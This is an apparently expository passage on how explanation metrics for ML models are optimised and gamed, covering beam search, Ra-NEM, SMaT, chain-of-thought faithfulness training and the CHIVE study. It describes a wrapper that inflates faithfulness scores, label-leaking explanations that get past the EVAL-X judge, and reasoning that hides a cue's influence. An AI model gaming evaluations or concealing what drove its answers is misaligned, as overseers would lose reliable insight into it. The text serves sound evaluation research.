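When a faithful explanation doesn't help its reader, estimating how well an ideal reader could use it helps show why. In one test in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a language model standing in for a person used a list of another model's most important internal features to judge whether that model's training data had included toxic comments. The ideal reader's performance stopped improving after three features, which already contained nearly all the useful information. The stand-in's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, still well short of the ideal. Most of the useful information was therefore in the explanation, but the stand-in didn't use it, so training the reader is more promising than adding features.

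When faithfulness is low but prediction is good, the faithfulness score itself may be wrong, perhaps because of an unsuitable replacement value. Comparing two inputs that differ in one respect can often show whether an explanation is faithful without such a score. Schneider and colleagues prove that if changing a single feature changes the output, an explanation that always gives that feature no weight is incomplete. A comparison can also expose a feature that an explanation wrongly includes. For example, the classifier labels two mushrooms without a foul smell as edible, even though one has green spores and the other doesn't, so it cannot be using the textbook rule.

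## Training explanations to score well on one measure

Once a measure becomes a target, it may stop measuring what its designers intended. Goodhart's law, as this is known, is a particular risk for explanations because each score is a proxy for something harder to observe, such as whether people understand the model. Several groups have optimised explanations for one score and then checked others. How much the other scores worsen seems to depend largely on how much the optimisation could change.

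### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

A computer can calculate a removal-based score for any explanation, so it can generate many explanations and keep the one that scores best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why anyone who trusts such a score would use LIME instead of searching for the explanation with the highest score. Occlusion already gets a perfect 1.000 on one score, the correlation between each word's importance and the effect of deleting it, because it ranks words by that effect.

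Zhou and Shah optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of words. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their film-review dataset, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used beam search, which builds a ranking one place at a time. The program tries each word in first place, calculates the part of the score this determines, and keeps the best 100 candidates. It then tries every remaining word in second place, keeps the best 100 again, and continues until every word is ranked. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already proposed searching for explanations that optimise either score with limited computation.

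| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words deleted to flip the label (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word deletions (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.004 |

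The search took slightly less time than LIME. Among the methods tested, it came first on one of the scores in the last two columns and third on the other, although it did not optimize for either. Zhou and Shah also shuffled the rankings slightly, because a ranking that relied on quirks of particular word combinations should lose its advantage quickly. The search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than the other methods' but remained the highest.

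All of these scores assume that deleting an important word changes the output. To check explanations more independently, Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels, inserted text that matched the labels, and trained a new model, which then had to rely on the insertions. When they inserted a single word such as "terrible", beam search, LIME and occlusion found it every time. When they inserted whole sentences under both labels, beam search put 67% of the inserted words at the top of its ranking and LIME put 72% there. When they inserted a sentence under only one label, beam search reached 92% and LIME 84%. Zhou and Shah attribute beam search's advantage in the one-label test to that test's resemblance to the target score.

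A photograph has far more pixels than a sentence has words, so Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a separate network to rank the pixels in one step. For each training image, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the network ranks highest, and replaces the others. The classifier itself never changes. If p is the probability it gives to the class it predicted for the full image, then

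loss = −p(image with only the top k pixels kept).

Because k is random, reducing the average loss raises the insertion score, which is the average height of the insertion curve. Selecting the top k pixels is all-or-nothing, so the program uses a smooth approximation to compute how the network's ranking should change.

Across four ImageNet classifiers, this method, called Ra-NEM, averaged 0.494 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and ran roughly 3,000 times faster. It also did well on measures it wasn't trained on. On ResNet-50, deleting 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the label, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM's maps were the most stable under slight noise, and they changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues scrambled the classifier's parameters, as maps that depend on the classifier should.

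Two of the checks are weaker than they look. Ra-NEM's network takes the classifier's internal activity as input instead of the picture, so scrambling the classifier also scrambles the network's input. Ra-NEM also outscored RISE and integrated gradients whether the replacement was noise, zeros or blur, but it had been trained with all three. On VGG16, an older classifier, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a map without testing it on the image.

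### Raising the score by changing the model

Both of those studies kept the model fixed. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, kept the explanations fixed and changed the model's outputs on texts with words missing. Such texts look so unlike ordinary writing that a second model can usually recognise them, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector and built it into a wrapper around the classifier. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the classifier. It gives the explained label a probability of 1 if the detector recognises the words an explanation cites, and 0 if it recognises the text left after those words are removed.

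On the invented review, the wrapper would leave the probability of "negative" at 0.94 for the full text, but raise it from 0.90 to 1 for "sequel" and "stale" alone and lower it from 0.35 to 0 for the review without those two words. Sufficiency would improve from 0.04 to −0.06 and comprehensiveness from 0.59 to 0.94, even though the classifier's output on whole reviews would stay the same.

The next table shows the results for real film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary reviews was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

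| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words do better on both scores than LIME did without it. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. This is fair if competitors can alter the model, but the attack is weaker evidence against using the scores to compare attribution methods on a fixed model. A developer would have to build this wrapper on purpose, but training a model to have high-scoring explanations could perhaps produce something similar unintentionally, since the model's outputs on altered texts can change without affecting its ordinary use.

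Using a separate model as the judge does not solve the problem. EVAL-X, an evaluation method designed to detect explanations that merely encode the output, trains a judge on texts with random words missing and tests how often it can recover the correct label from the cited words. Hsia and colleagues got explanations of this kind past it by citing the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. Given ten such words per review, the judge was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. These explanations used nothing from the classifier except its output. They would probably look plausible too, since people expect an explanation of a negative prediction to cite words typical of negative reviews.

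### Teaching the explainer through a student

Simulatability should be harder to inflate because a recipient has to predict what the model does, but label leakage can still inflate it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, describe earlier explainers that learned to leak the label by highlighting only punctuation or common words. To avoid this, they use the student protocol of Pruthi and colleagues.

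Their method, SMaT, has two loops. Let T be the explained model, which stays fixed, S a student with parameters θ, and E an explainer with parameters φ. The inner loop trains the student to match the model's outputs and the explainer's importance scores:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises [mismatch between S(x) and T(x)] + β × [mismatch between the student's importance scores and E's].

The number β sets how much the explanations count. The outer loop tests the student without explanations on other inputs and updates the explainer to reduce the student's errors:

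φ* = the φ that minimises [mismatch between S(x), using θ*(φ), and T(x)].

The explanations affect what the student learns, so the student's trained parameters, θ*(φ), depend on the explainer's parameters, φ. This dependence links the two loops and lets the program calculate how a small change to the explainer would have changed the student's later errors. Fully training a student before every such change would take too long, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between one step of student training and one update to the explainer.

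The explainer is a weighted mixture of the model's attention heads, components that each distribute attention over the input differently. The text classifier has 48 heads, so the explainer had only 48 weights to learn, and many ended up at zero. This presumably gave the explainer little capacity for a hidden code.

| Highlights during training | Student matches the model, 500 film reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
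| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| SMaT | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

A student trained on 500 reviews with SMaT explanations learned more than one trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. The comparison favours SMaT somewhat, because its outer loop had used additional outputs from the model to tune the explainer. Gains were smaller on photographs. With 2,250 training images, students matched 83.1% of the model's outputs with SMaT, 82.5% with average attention and 81.2% with no explanations. On a third task, scoring the quality of translations, a simple gradient method slightly outperformed SMaT when the training set was largest.

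Fernandes and colleagues then checked plausibility, which they had not trained for. They compared the highlights with words people had marked in film reviews, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SMaT scored 0.73, average attention 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53. The best single attention head scored 0.75, but identifying it required the human marks. For photographs, three volunteers ranked explanations by how well they matched their own reasons, and SMaT came first. On translations, SMaT scored about the same as the best gradient method.

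Optimising explanations for a student therefore did not reduce their plausibility here. This may be because the text classifier was right 91% of the time and so probably relied mostly on words that people would also choose. A classifier that relied on the word "sequel" would be a harder test.

### Rewarding explanations that help a simulator

A language model can word its explanations freely, so training can change them in many more ways than it can change 48 weights. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the word whose removal most reduced the probability of their answer. On a sentiment dataset, the share of cases in which removing the named word changed the answer rose from 12% to 30% for a smaller model and from 14% to 26% for a larger one. Removing the words used for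 training changed the answer in only about a third of cases, which left little room for further improvement. The gains carried over to explanations that named several words and to other forms of explanation, such as editing the text to reverse the answer. All of these tests measure whether an edit changes the answer, so they don't show whether a reader could predict the model's behavior.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train for such predictions directly. Their algorithm repeats the following steps for up to six rounds, using pairs of questions it has prepared in advance:

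1. It takes a question containing a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the same question without the cue.
2. The model answers both, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. A simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning.
4. If the prediction from the reasoning is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected its answer, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
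5. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

If r⁺ and y⁺ are successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ are unsuccessful reasoning and its answer, the loss for question x is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right. The training does not penalise the model for following a professor's opinion, only for reasoning that hides the opinion's influence or invents one.

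Most cues leave most answers unchanged, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would have high accuracy. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which multiplies the share of influenced answers the simulator detects by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies, then takes the square root. Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by at least 31 points on all four main datasets. On natural language inference, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that simulators can succeed without using an explanation. Here, however, the predictions made without the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

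Hase and Potts also tested on cues and datasets they had not used in training. The G-mean reached 81% on new cues. A smaller model trained on general exam questions went from 25% to 72% on medical ones. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than two points.

The method worked much less well beyond persuasive cues. For cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for persuasive cues. In a second version of the method, a language model writes varied related questions instead of removing a cue. This version improved simulation accuracy by only about two points, and it brought no improvement on the general exam questions. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two versions. Another experiment suggests why varied questions are difficult. When the cue appeared only in the second question, the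 model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess did not help the simulator.

On two of the four datasets with varied questions, the simulator improved just as it would have without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Training for simulatability can therefore make a model easier to predict without improving its explanations. Greater predictability is not always desirable. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes a similar training objective, gives the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. An explanation of that rule would score perfectly, even though the rule is a poor one. Hase and Potts found that setting R above 5 in their own method could have a related side effect, making the model follow cues more often. In most of the highest-weighted examples, a cue had changed the answer, so training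 reinforced the changed answers along with the explanations.

### Explanations of behaviour in realistic transcripts

A planted cue is the one obvious thing for an explanation to mention. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied behaviour with less obvious causes, mostly in real user conversations. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for something unexpected in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and a separate judge reviews the evidence.

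In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only one of 30. The original names had apparently suggested the wrong range. Each such experiment yields a claim that a specific edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15.

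Karvonen and colleagues first used these claims to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity: natural language autoencoders, activation oracles (models that answer questions about the activity) and sparse autoencoders (which split the activity into labelled features). A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, judged each claim from the transcript, either alone or with one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

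The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tried to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out because it appears in the model's activity but not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part. A tool developed to do well on planted quirks may therefore be of little use for explaining ordinary mistakes.

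They also trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on two tasks. The first was to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour. This training improved both models on new investigations, on transcripts from a different source and on planted cues, and brought them close to Opus 4.8 on the new investigations. The second task was to write a report listing the causes of a behaviour, with an experiment to support each one. Five simulators then judged claims with and without the model's explanation. The explanations did not help before training. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate.

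Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models' predictions about edits were confident and specific but often wrong. The models had learned from reports of real experiments, but had no experiments to draw on when explaining a new behaviour. Strong simulators could already predict well from the transcript, so relying on a false report could reduce their accuracy more. An evaluator who used only a weak simulator would have recorded a success.

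The same problem appeared with the planted cues. Before training, the smaller model's explanations attributed the answer to the user's stated opinion in 1% of cases, whether or not the opinion had affected it. After training, they did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% where it had not. The model had barely learned to distinguish the two kinds of case, though a measure that counted only the influences it mentioned would show a huge improvement. The larger model distinguished them better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

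Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that helped a simulator, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate reports, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. Applying Hase and Potts's reward to realistic transcripts would show whether it prevents the confident errors. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their tests may understate what the models learned. When a behaviour had a single clear trigger, the models named that trigger more often after training than before, but the same system had produced both the training reports and the test's answers.

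### What to hold out

None of these studies tested whether people could predict a model better from the optimised explanations. If people will read the explanations, this is the most important test to hold out from training. It should include inputs on which the model is wrong, because only those would expose an explanation like the textbook rule for mushrooms.

For explanations optimised on a removal-based score, an evaluator should hold out at least one replacement value and one amount of removal. It also helps to plant a known cause in a separate model and check whether the method finds it. The evaluator can catch a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built by scoring the same explanations on the model from before optimisation. If they score higher on the optimised model, the change is in the model. If no earlier copy exists, probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1 on texts with words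 missing are suspicious.

Explanations trained for simulatability should be tested on a different recipient from the one used in training. For SMaT, this would be a student that does not learn through attention. For language models, it would be several simulators, including one stronger than the training simulator. The test should also include a type of input change that was left out of training entirely, since success with new professors and new datasets did not extend to cues against an answer. Comparing the model's answers before and after training then shows whether the explanations improved or the model only became more predictable.

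A held-out test works only if nobody uses it to make choices. If a developer trains 20 explainers and releases the one with the best held-out score, that score has become a target too, and the evaluator needs new inputs and preferably a new kind of test.
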